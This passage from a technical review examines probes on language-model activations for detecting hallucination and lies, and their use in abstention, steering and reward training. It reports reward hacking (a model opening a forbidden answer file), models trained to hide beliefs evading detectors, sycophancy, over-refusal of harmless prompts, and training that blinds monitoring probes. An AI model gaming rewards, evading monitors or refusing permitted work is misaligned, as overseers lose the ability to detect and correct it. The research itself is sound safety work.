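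A bigger problem is that a detector can score well by recognising which model wrote an answer. GPT-4 made unsupported statements in 9.3% of its RAGTruth answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8%. Suppose a detector can only tell which of these two models wrote an answer. If it gives every Mistral answer the higher score, its AUC on an equal mix of the two is 0.76. Pooling several models in one test therefore inflates the AUC of any detector that picks up on style. The probe's AUC was 0.894 on all six models together, but averaged 0.857 when Rathmayr and colleagues tested it on one model at a time.

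A stricter test compares the probe with a classifier that uses many features of the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solve hard mathematics problems in long written chains of reasoning. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

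The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and this probe's lead was smaller. The lead was still reliably above zero, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction. The probe therefore adds some information beyond those features, but less than an AUC of 0.81 suggests. The choice of text classifier also matters, because a logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse, and using it as the only comparison would have made the probe look better.

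Artificial test data can make the comparison too easy. O'Neill and colleagues tested observers on news summaries. A GPT-4.1 model had written both the faithful and the false sentences, using different instructions for each. They report F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Their probe scored 0.99, but it may have been detecting differences in style caused by the two sets of instructions. On stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the probe scored 0.75 and a measure of word overlap scored 0.66.

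### When errors are rare

Suppose a long answer contains 60 claims, of which 6 are false. A probe catches 80% of the false claims and also flags 10% of the true ones. It will flag 4.8 false claims and 5.4 true ones on average, so about five real catches come with five false alarms, and one false claim slips through. The general rule is

odds that a flagged claim is false = odds before the flag × (share of false claims flagged ÷ share of true claims flagged)

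Here the odds are 6/54 × 0.8/0.1, or about 0.89, which is a probability of 47%. The same probe gives very different results as the share of false claims changes:

| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The AUC would be the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common false claims are. As the model improves and makes fewer false claims, a probe's warnings become less reliable, even if the probe gets no worse.

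Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.76 across all six models, where 35% of answers contained an unsupported statement. Its F1 was 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where only about a tenth did. The lower error rate explains most of the drop. A detector that catches 80% of bad answers and flags 16% of good ones would have an F1 of 0.76 at the higher error rate and 0.49 at the lower one. The probe was also worse at ranking bad answers above good ones for these two models, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82.

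Rarity is an even bigger problem when a detector has to flag single tokens. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. In text from the small model SmolLM2, 2.4% of tokens were starting points. Their simplest detector had an AUC of 0.90, yet it caught only 39% of the starting points, and only 32% of its flags were correct.

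A developer should choose a probe's cutoff using text with the error rate expected in use, and report how many of the probe's flags are correct as well as the AUC.

### Truth, confidence or a surface pattern

Researchers disagree about whether a successful probe detects the model's representation of what is true, the model's confidence in its answer, or wording that correlates with truth in the training data.

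Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that the probes of the time had found such a pattern. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested it on scientific statements after training it on other topics. On the last layer, it got 83% of plain statements right but only 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". That accuracy is worse than guessing, and is what one would expect from a probe that mostly ignores the "not". When they added the plain versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 53–60%, depending on the layer.

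The label-free method of Burns and colleagues failed in a more instructive way. For a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻, it looks for a probe p that makes this loss small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. A probe that represents truth can make both terms zero, but so can one that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Levinstein and Herrmann got almost exactly the latter. On the last layer, their probe gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%. The normalisation step that Burns and colleagues had proposed to prevent this did not help here.

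Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would help with negation. Their deeper objection is that it can't rule out every property a probe might learn instead of truth. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and such statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that had learned to detect "true and easy to verify" would pass every test on such data. The objection applies directly to Obeso and colleagues, whose labels come from a web search.

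Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that a probe can extract correct predictions that the model does not use. They compare it to a person who forecasts share prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend on the uncle, but they are not his beliefs. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly. Marks and Tegmark found that they did for simple statements, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction they identified, though only for statements of that kind.

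Orgad and colleagues offer evidence that a probe can provide information beyond the model's answers. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. The gains were largest on questions where the model had no preference for the right answer, including those it usually got wrong. Accuracy on those questions rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, and choosing the most frequent answer would have failed on them. Orgad and colleagues concluded that a model can encode the right answer and still keep writing a wrong one. Because probes transferred poorly between tasks, they think the model has several separate signals of truth, each tied to a skill.

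*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) suggests that probes and outputs disagree mostly because one or the other is uncertain. It compares the two on yes-or-no questions with GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Probes were more accurate in all six tests, by margins from under 1 to about 20 percentage points. If the models had held back answers that they represented clearly, the probe would often have been confidently right when the output was confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets, and on the third the probe also made many mistakes.

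The probes' main advantage was calibration, and their comparison with the model's outputs was unfair. In a 2023 talk, Casper explained that a probe trains on many labelled examples while the model answers without any. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on factual assertions, but lost by 1.7 on general questions. Averaging the probe's probabilities with those of the untrained model beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so each provided some information the other lacked.

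These models were small even for 2023, and the researchers tried only one prompt format in each experiment. Orgad and colleagues later got their result with stronger models that wrote their answers freely. But their probe was also trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, and the models were not, so Casper's objection still applies. A fair comparison would use a model trained on the same examples.

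*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. A probe can do well on a mixture of characters by recognising the character, but this does not help it tell one character's right answers from its wrong ones.

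Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities was much less accurate on these models than on models prompted to lie. A language model that judged the models' written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

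Asking the model can also be a strong baseline for detecting lies. Anthropic found that models classified their own statements as truthful or not with an average AUC of 0.82, even when developers had trained them to lie. This is much higher than Obeso and colleagues got by asking models about their own long answers. The gap makes sense because a model trained to lie usually has the right answer available, unlike a model that makes up a birthday.

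One proposed remedy is a probe with more than two classes, which doesn't have to label every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use one in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, where they argue that earlier methods rest on three flawed assumptions.

No single interpretation fits all of this evidence. The failures on negation and role-play show that some probes follow surface patterns or context, while the success of observers shows that a probe can be useful without measuring the writer's own confidence. What a probe has learned probably depends on its training data, but for a warning system this matters less than whether the probe works on the text it will monitor.

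### Abstaining

The simplest response to a probe's warning is to withhold the answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Their system scored every token as the model wrote it, and if any score passed a cutoff, it stopped the answer and replaced it with an admission such as "I don't know".

Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the cutoff made the model attempt fewer questions and get a larger share of them right, but any meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this tradeoff impractical for ordinary use.

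Withholding flagged claims also removes true ones, so it is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does enough harm. In the 60-claim example, a flagged claim still has a 53% chance of being true. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, the model should make the flagged claims if the confidence threshold t is 0.5. At t = 0.9, it should withhold them and keep the rest, which are 98% likely to be true.

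Stopping at the first flag also cannot work for long answers. If the probe flags each true claim with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, an answer with 60 true claims and no errors has less than a 0.2% chance of finishing without a flag. A system for long answers has to act on individual claims, for instance by retracting or correcting them.

### Passing doubtful claims to a costlier check

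A false alarm does less damage if the warning leads to a check instead of a refusal. In the 60-claim example, the probe would send about 10 claims to a web search, a sixth of the searches needed to check all 60. If the search always gave the right verdict, it would remove about five of the six false claims and keep all the true ones. The false claim that the probe missed would remain, so it makes sense to set a lower cutoff for searching than for abstaining, and run more searches.

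This arrangement, in which a test that needs little compute decides what goes to one that needs more, is called a cascade. It can backfire if the second test also produces an uncertain score. Rathmayr and colleagues started with LettuceDetect, a detector that looks for unsupported stretches of text without using a language model's activations. When its score for an answer was uncertain, they replaced that score with the probe's. The AUC rose by 0.02 to 0.03, but the best achievable F1 fell by 0.03 to 0.04 because the two detectors' scores are distributed differently and no single cutoff suited the mixture.

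Averaging the two scores for every answer worked better, raising AUC from 0.864 to 0.924 and F1 from 0.792 to 0.820. Part of the F1 gain came from choosing the weights on the test answers, and with equal weights F1 was 0.804. A search that ends in a clear verdict should avoid the problem of mixed scales, but a cascade from a probe to semantic entropy might still have it.

In long reasoning, a warning could trigger another attempt, which takes more compute, but it does not show whether a retry would help. Subhnil and colleagues sampled many continuations from different points in each failed solution. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. In other cases, a new attempt could have succeeded from any point, and in the rest, a single step had ruined a promising solution. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated the solution as more likely right than wrong in 47% of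 the failures that a retry could have fixed and 81% of those caused by a single step. Most of the single-step failures would therefore not have triggered a second attempt.

Going back to just before the mistake would require knowing which step it was in. No single probe located that step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone. Sampling continuations does find it, but takes much more compute.

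### Steering the activations

A system can also try to prevent the false statement by changing the activations while the model writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this with attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They fitted a probe to each head in LLaMA-7B and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. At every new token, they added

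α · σ · θ

to each selected head's activations. Here θ is the direction from the average activations of false answers to those of true answers, σ is the usual spread of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, and scored each model by multiplying its share of true answers by its share of informative ones. Truthfulness alone would give a perfect score to a model that always says "I have no comment". The method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, a similar model, it raised the share of true answers from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of informative ones from about 93% to 84%.

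A direction that detects errors well may steer the model poorly. On LLaMA-7B, shifting the activations along the probe's own weights raised the TruthfulQA score only from 30.5% to 34.8%, while shifting them along the difference between the averages raised it to 42.3%. Prompting the model with example answers scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering, when both methods could use 5% of the questions. Steering also improved accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points on three other benchmarks. All of these models date from 2023, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

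A later experiment shows that steering can appear to reduce hallucination by making text repetitive, since repetitive text makes few new claims that could be false. O'Neill and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B summarise news articles and added their probe's direction to its activations once, at the start of each summary. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each summary contained a hallucination. When they steered strongly towards hallucination, 86% of the summaries contained one and fewer than 5% were repetitive. When they steered equally strongly away from it, 35% contained one, but 84% were repetitive.

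The same pattern appeared when they ran a probe for the larger Gemma-2-9B over a million passages of ordinary text. The passages it rated least like hallucinations were full of repeated phrases. The direction seems to separate new content from repetition as well as false content from true. A developer who measured only the hallucination rate would have counted the repetitive summaries as an improvement.

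## Training a model with a probe's score as the reward

Steering has to act every time the model runs, whereas training changes the weights once. But training needs a reward for every rollout, and one training run can involve millions of rollouts. Checking the statements in all of them by web search is slow and expensive. A probe trained to predict the results of these checks adds little computation, so several groups have used a probe's score as all or part of the reward.

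### Subtracting a probe's score from a learned reward

Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a language model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. It can pick up people's taste for agreement, much as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did, and make the chatbot sycophantic. But the reward model's activations may distinguish flattery from honest advice even when its reward does not. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a linear probe to those activations and subtracted its score from the reward:

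R̂ = R − λ · S

Here R is the original reward and S is the probe's weighted sum, which is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. They set the strength λ so that, across 32 answers to the same request, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward.

Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on only about 400 examples. The first examples covered matters of opinion, where any agreement with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained on these alone would also have penalised a model for agreeing that the earth is round. They therefore added questions with known answers, and counted agreement on these as sycophantic only when the user and the model were both wrong. The finished probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

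They tested the penalty by using it to select answers, without training a model on it. A chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and they chose the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then judged whether that comment was more positive than one written for a user who had given no opinion. Without this selection, comments from the chatbot Starling-LM were more positive in 70% of cases when the user claimed to like the poem and 7% when the user claimed to dislike it. On 300 poems, selecting by the ordinary reward of a model called UltraRM widened this kind of gap as the number of comments grew, while selecting by the penalised reward narrowed it. With a second reward model, the ordinary reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

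Selecting among finished answers does not show how training against the penalty would change a model. The probe's examples also included comments on other poems, with a neutral comment as the non-sycophantic answer, so the penalty may have favoured bland comments over honest ones. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments became less useful.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the penalty a theoretical basis. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training with a reward model.) Let π₀ be the model before this training and β the strength of the usual penalty for drifting away from it. Ordinary training then leads to a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(R/β). Now look for the policy closest to that one that is no more sycophantic than π₀. If A is a detector's score for agreement, the solution multiplies the probability of each answer by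 exp(−μA), with μ just large enough to meet the limit. The result is

π ∝ π₀ · exp((R − λA)/β), with λ = βμ

Ordinary training with the reward R − λA would reach this policy. Subtracting a penalty is therefore the smallest change that stops training from adding sycophancy, provided the detector is reliable. The paper cites Papadatos and Freedman as empirical support, although they tested only selection.

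A later training experiment was less encouraging. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model that becomes much more sycophantic when it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured sycophancy in two-turn conversations where the model answers a factual question and the user then insists that the answer is wrong. Penalising individual training answers for sycophancy worked about as well as lowering the learning rate, which also reduces what the model learns. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the training answers sycophantic, so there was little for the penalty to correct. They got better results by penalising how much the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction in its activations.

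### How RLFR rewards a correction

In February 2026, Aaditya Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used a probe-based reward to reduce hallucination. *Features as Rewards* describes their method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards). They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's open 12-billion-parameter chatbot, on the fact-seeking prompts of LongFact++.

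The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, which checked nearly 5 million claims in about 77,000 of Gemma's answers. It checked each claim twice and treated it as unsettled if the two verdicts differed. It labeled 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest unsettled. Prasad and colleagues counted only the unsupported claims as hallucinations, whereas Obeso and colleagues also counted the unsettled ones.

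The method uses four probes. The first finds claims by predicting, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before. The second estimates the probability that a claim is false, and flags the claim if that probability is at least 0.7. Gemma then receives the flagged claim in a fresh context, with a prompt that describes the text as a student's work and the claim as a detail that a grader doubts. It must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and write a short continuation to match, typically starting with "actually, let me check that". One of the remaining probes grades corrections, and the other grades retractions. RLFR is not multi-turn training in the full sense, because this follow-up is a single step without a user and the reward doesn't cover later turns.

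None of the four probes is strictly linear. The probe that finds claims is a four-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network that language models use. The other three use attention, which gives some tokens more weight than others. Leaving out scaling, and with a single set of attention weights where the real probes have 8 to 32, the score is

score = w · Σ_i a_i V h_i, where a_i = exp(q · K h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · K h_j)

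As before, h_i stands for the activations at token i. The probe learns the vectors w and q and the matrices V and K. If all the weights a_i were equal, this would be a linear probe on the average activations. Because the weights depend on the activations, the probe can give more weight to the one wrong name in a long claim.

Before training, when Gemma was shown its own claims that Gemini had marked as false, it tried to correct 48%, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, and most of the others failed to address the error. Retractions succeeded 69% of the time, because they only had to identify the doubtful detail and withdraw it. If corrections and retractions had earned equal rewards, the model would have had little incentive to attempt a correction.

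The reward therefore favours corrections. Let p be the probe's probability that the reply resolves the error, and let clip(·) keep a number between 0.1 and 0.95. The main rules are:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Too vague, or mentions the "student" | 0 |
| Maintains the claim | 0 |
| Corrects the claim | clip(p) |
| Retracts the claim | 0.65 × clip(p − λ) |

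In effect, the probe's score is multiplied by checks for legibility and relevance, which a frozen copy of Gemma makes by reading the text. The number λ starts at 0 and is adjusted after each step to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of 60 to 40. Each adjustment is 0.2 times the difference between the actual share of retractions and 0.4.

Suppose one reply is a retraction with p = 0.8 and another is a correction with p = 0.5. At first the retraction gets a reward of 0.52 and the correction 0.50. If 60% of all replies are retractions, λ rises to 0.04, and the retraction's reward falls to 0.49, below the correction's.

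For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 replies, and training makes those that score above average more likely. The run lasted 360 steps. The two grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the replies, not those of the model being trained. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, though this doesn't guarantee that the probes stay accurate.

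### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 test prompts, Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original Gemma. Their counts of false claims, averaged over three runs, show how the reduction builds up:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction added |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no corrections in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
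| After counting the errors that corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Without the probes, the trained model reduces hallucinations by only 10%, rather than 58%. That 10% is still an improvement in the model's first drafts, which the reward never graded directly. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement did not come from saying less.

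The largest part, 35 points, comes from inserting each correction straight after the flagged claim and letting the model continue. This may help because later claims no longer build on the error, or because the model becomes more careful after a few corrections. Answers with inserted corrections also contained fewer claims, 59.1 on average, but this explains little of the drop to 9.6 false claims, since 59.1 claims at the original error rate would include about 16 false ones.

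The last 13 points come from errors that the corrections resolve. The monitor, meaning the two probes that find and flag claims, was right in 85% of its flags (precision) and caught 56% of the false claims (recall). The model fixed 22% of the errors the monitor caught and properly retracted another 36%. Per answer, about three false claims were resolved, two were caught but not resolved, and four were missed.

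The monitor also flagged about one true claim per answer, and the trained model gave up almost all of these. Before training, Gemma had kept 29% to 44% of its wrongly flagged claims, depending on the run. The reward is probably the cause, since it gives nothing for keeping a claim, even a true one. The 13 points remain after subtracting these new errors.

A successful retraction leaves the false claim in the response and adds a disclaimer after it. In one randomly chosen example, Gemma invented a 2018 paper on thermoelectric materials, then wrote that it was not familiar with the paper and advised the reader to check. Other retractions go too far. Gemma made up a businessman as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxing stock dividends. When it retracted that claim, it also suggested that the case did not exist.

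Some of the 58% reduction does not depend on reinforcement learning. The next table breaks down the reduction, in percentage points, for five versions of the system. The figures for three of them are calculated from the published counts, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| System | First drafts | Effect on later text | Errors resolved, net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma with monitor, corrections inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
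| Gemma fine-tuned on the grading probes' data, corrections inserted | −1 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
| RLFR, corrections kept out of the text | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| RLFR, corrections inserted, one reply per flag | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| RLFR, corrections inserted, best of 32 replies | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

An untrained model with a monitor achieves more than half of the headline figure. Reinforcement learning adds about 27 points to that, and ordinary fine-tuning adds 8, though the researchers ran the fine-tuned version only once. After training, generating 32 replies and keeping the one the probe rates highest adds very little.

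Training did make the corrections themselves much better. With corrections kept out of the text and one reply per flag, the share of caught errors that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52%. After 60 steps, the model retracted half of the caught errors and fixed fewer than 3%. By step 96, retractions had fallen to 21% and fixes had risen to 10%, probably because λ reduced the reward for retractions.

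The researchers also tested whether Gemma could grade its own replies in words instead. They had the untrained model write 256 replies to each flagged claim, then selected one reply using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' selections resolved 34% of the caught errors, compared with 22% for Gemma's. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings had made it hallucinate more. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had learned from more than 600,000 replies graded by Gemini, while Gemma had no graded examples.

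### Costs and limits of RLFR

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps took 12.43 hours on 128 processors, which cost about $3,818. Using Gemini instead would have meant grading 32,768 replies per step. At $35 per thousand web searches, Prasad and colleagues estimate that this would have cost at least $344,064, or 90 times as much. (Goodfire's post on *Features as Rewards* gives a lower figure for the whole training run, roughly $2,500.)

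The comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 replies. At the same price and with one search per request, this would cost roughly $58,000. Including it makes the saving for a single run closer to sixfold than ninetyfold. The saving grows with further runs on the same model, because the probes can be reused without new labels. However, the model might have learned in fewer steps from Gemini's more accurate grades, which would reduce the saving.

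The most serious weakness is that the same Gemini pipeline produced the training labels and the final results. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of correction, the grading probes learn to reward it, the model learns to write it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches but do not report how often they agreed with Gemini. Gemini also judged a blind comparison of answers from the original and trained models, and preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

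Evidence about side effects is also limited. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while nine other benchmarks changed by a percentage point or less. Some of those nine may not be sensitive enough to show damage. The original Gemma scored 23.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH in the researchers' setup, compared with the 83.8% Google reports, so the score probably depends heavily on how the software extracts answers.

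Inserted corrections also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the model first made a valid correction but later wrote that it did not know the case. It kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. RLFR never trains the model to continue after its own corrections, even though most of the 58% arises in that situation. The researchers suggest that multi-turn training might solve the problem.

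All of these results come from one 12-billion-parameter model and one style of prompt, which asks for as many specific facts as possible. In a model that makes fewer errors, a larger share of the monitor's flags would probably be false alarms. If that model had learned to give up every flagged claim, those false alarms would make it give up correct claims.

### Penalising agents that answer from documents

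A system from October 2026 puts an internal signal into the reward for a series of actions. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained three agents to answer questions from supplied passages. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) One agent rewrites the question, the next selects passages and the last writes the answer. All three use the same frozen language model, each with its own small set of trainable weights, and all receive the same reward at the end:

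reward = F1 − 0.08 · H

In this formula, F1 measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. H is the hallucination risk, from 0 to 1, that a small neural network called the critic assigns. The penalty is mild, since even the highest risk lowers the reward only as much as losing eight percentage points of overlap would.

Each attention head in the language model outputs a list of numbers for every token, and the critic uses only the size of that list, √(x₁² + x₂² + …). Jia and colleagues compared true and false answers from TruthfulQA and kept the 10% of heads whose output sizes best separated the two. They trained the critic on those heads and then froze it. Its AUC on held-out TruthfulQA answers was 0.76, so it is a fairly weak detector.

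The main comparison is with MMOA-RAG, an earlier system that trains a similar trio of agents on word overlap alone. GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers to questions from RAGTruth contained anything that the passages did not support:

| Language model | MMOA-RAG | With the critic's penalty | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 21.2% | 34% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.3% | 24.7% | 19% |
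| Llama2-13B | 31.0% | 27.7% | 11% |

A second judge from another model family gave similar rates for the new system on two of the three models, but did not rescore MMOA-RAG. Average accuracy rose on all three models, so the lower rates did not come with fewer correct answers.

It is less clear that the critic caused the improvement. When Jia and colleagues removed it, they reported only how well the answers matched the references, not how often the answers contained unsupported claims. As a control, they also randomly shuffled the critic's scores among the answers. On RAGTruth, F1 was 44.4 without the critic, 46.2 with shuffled scores and 47.9 with the real ones, so about half of the gain appeared even when the penalties carried no information about the answers. But shuffling reduced the share of the relevant words that the answers recovered, which was 43.8 without the critic, 38.2 with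 shuffled scores and 48.1 with real ones. The real scores probably help, but differences between single runs could account for part of these gaps.

The TruthfulQA critic also learned to separate truths from misconceptions, whereas the agents need to avoid claims that the passages don't support. A critic trained on RAGTruth's own labels reached an AUC of 0.74 with the same kind of input, so the attention heads carry information about support, but the TruthfulQA critic may not detect it.

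In one of the paper's examples, the reward penalizes an accurate answer, which encourages the model to guess. The question was why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died, and none of the selected passages gave a cause. The model answered "not mentioned". The reference answer was "stroke", so the overlap was zero, and the critic added a penalty for high risk. Jia and colleagues present this as the critic detecting a problematic answer, but the answer was accurate given those passages.

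### When training goes too far

A reward can also make a model take the intended behaviour too far. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze tried to train Qwen3-8B to stop inventing details about people who do not exist. The reward was a linear readout of activations at a single token in a frozen copy of the model. It gave high scores to admissions of ignorance about invented researchers and to confident answers about real ones. In the first attempts, which only maximised this score, the model increasingly denied knowing real people too.

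kalomaze then made two changes. The training prompts now included real and invented people in equal numbers, and the reward encouraged scores like those of good example answers instead of the highest possible score. After about 300 steps, the model questioned invented people more often and still answered questions about real ones. Because both changes came together, the experiment does not show which one mattered. It was also a small test on one model.

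Fel and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a frozen copy to train models not to answer harmful requests. They rewarded each answer according to its position along the direction between the average activations of harmful and safe answers. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the harmfulness score on a standard set of requests fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 20%. With much longer training, answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as safe.

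The results were better when the probe's score was only part of the reward. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles without opening a file that contained the target number. When the reward was based only on success, the model soon opened the file every time. When the reward also included a penalty computed from a frozen model's activations, it almost never opened the file, and it solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. A model that refused to act would have earned nothing for the puzzles, so the task limited how much the penalty could change the model's behavior.

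## Whether a probe stays accurate once a model is trained on it

A reward computed from a probe can rise because the model writes fewer false statements or because it writes false statements that the probe fails to flag. The training curve looks the same in both cases. In the second case, the developer ends up with as many errors as before and a detector that misses them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

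### How directly training can act on the probe

The risk depends partly on how the probe enters training. Let s be the probe's estimate that a rollout τ contains a false statement, and suppose the probe reads the activations of the model in training. Lowering the average of s means following its gradient, which Fel and colleagues split into two terms:

∇E[s] = E[s · ∇ log π(τ)] + E[∇s(τ)]

Here π(τ) is the probability that the policy writes τ, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the model's weights. The first term makes the model less likely to write a false sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The second term changes the activations so that the same sentence gets a lower score, but it doesn't make the model less likely to write it.

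The possible designs run from the most direct to the least:

| Use of the probe | What training does to the score of a given sentence |
|---|---|
| Gradients pass through the probe | Lowers it directly, through the second term |
| The score is a reward, read from the policy's own activations | Does not target it, but it can drift as the weights change |
| The score is a reward, read from a frozen copy | Leaves it fixed |
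| The probe only ranks samples or reduces noise | Does not target it, and the reward comes from elsewhere |

Using a frozen copy does not remove the risk, because every probe misclassifies some sentences and training rewards false sentences that the probe scores as true.

### When gradients pass through the probe

Fel and colleagues compared the first three designs on their arithmetic puzzles, where the model must not open a file containing the target number. They fitted a probe to detect the forbidden action, trained the model each way, and then retested the original probe. They ran a similar comparison on harmful requests. The puzzle figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions, and the harmful-request figures are AUCs. In both rows, 0.5 means guessing.

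| Task | Original probe before training | After training with gradients through the probe | After training with the score only as a reward | New linear probe after training with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful requests | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

On the puzzles, all three designs almost eliminated the forbidden action. A probe can therefore stop working even when training has fixed the behaviour, and a developer who relied on that probe could not tell.

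The damage grew with longer training. After 400 updates of Mistral-7B with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A new linear probe still reached at least 0.83. These figures may be too favourable, because Fel and colleagues measured them on text from an existing dataset or from the model before this training. In use, a probe has to classify what the trained model writes.

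*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training a model against a fixed probe with training it against an updated one, passing gradients through the probe in both cases. When the probe stayed fixed, its score improved but the model kept giving many harmful answers. When the researchers refitted the probe to the model's current activations after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer.

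They also used updated probes to train Qwen3-14B to be more honest. In their test, the trained model contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure less often than the original did. In one example, a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the animal was real. After training, a newly fitted linear probe detected dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model.

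Fel and colleagues found that the original probe's accuracy fell by a similar amount whether or not they refitted the training probe during training. A developer who trains a model on a probe therefore needs to fit a new one for monitoring, which requires labelled examples.

Even a new linear probe may miss information that is still in the activations. Fel and colleagues tried to erase information about the backgrounds of bird photographs from an image model's activations. After one erasure method, a new linear probe had an AUC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. They propose five levels of testing after training: the original probe, a new linear probe at the same layer, a nonlinear probe at that layer, a probe at another layer, and a separate model that reads only the input or output. Success at the last level shows that the behaviour can still be detected, but not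 that it can be detected from the trained model's activations.

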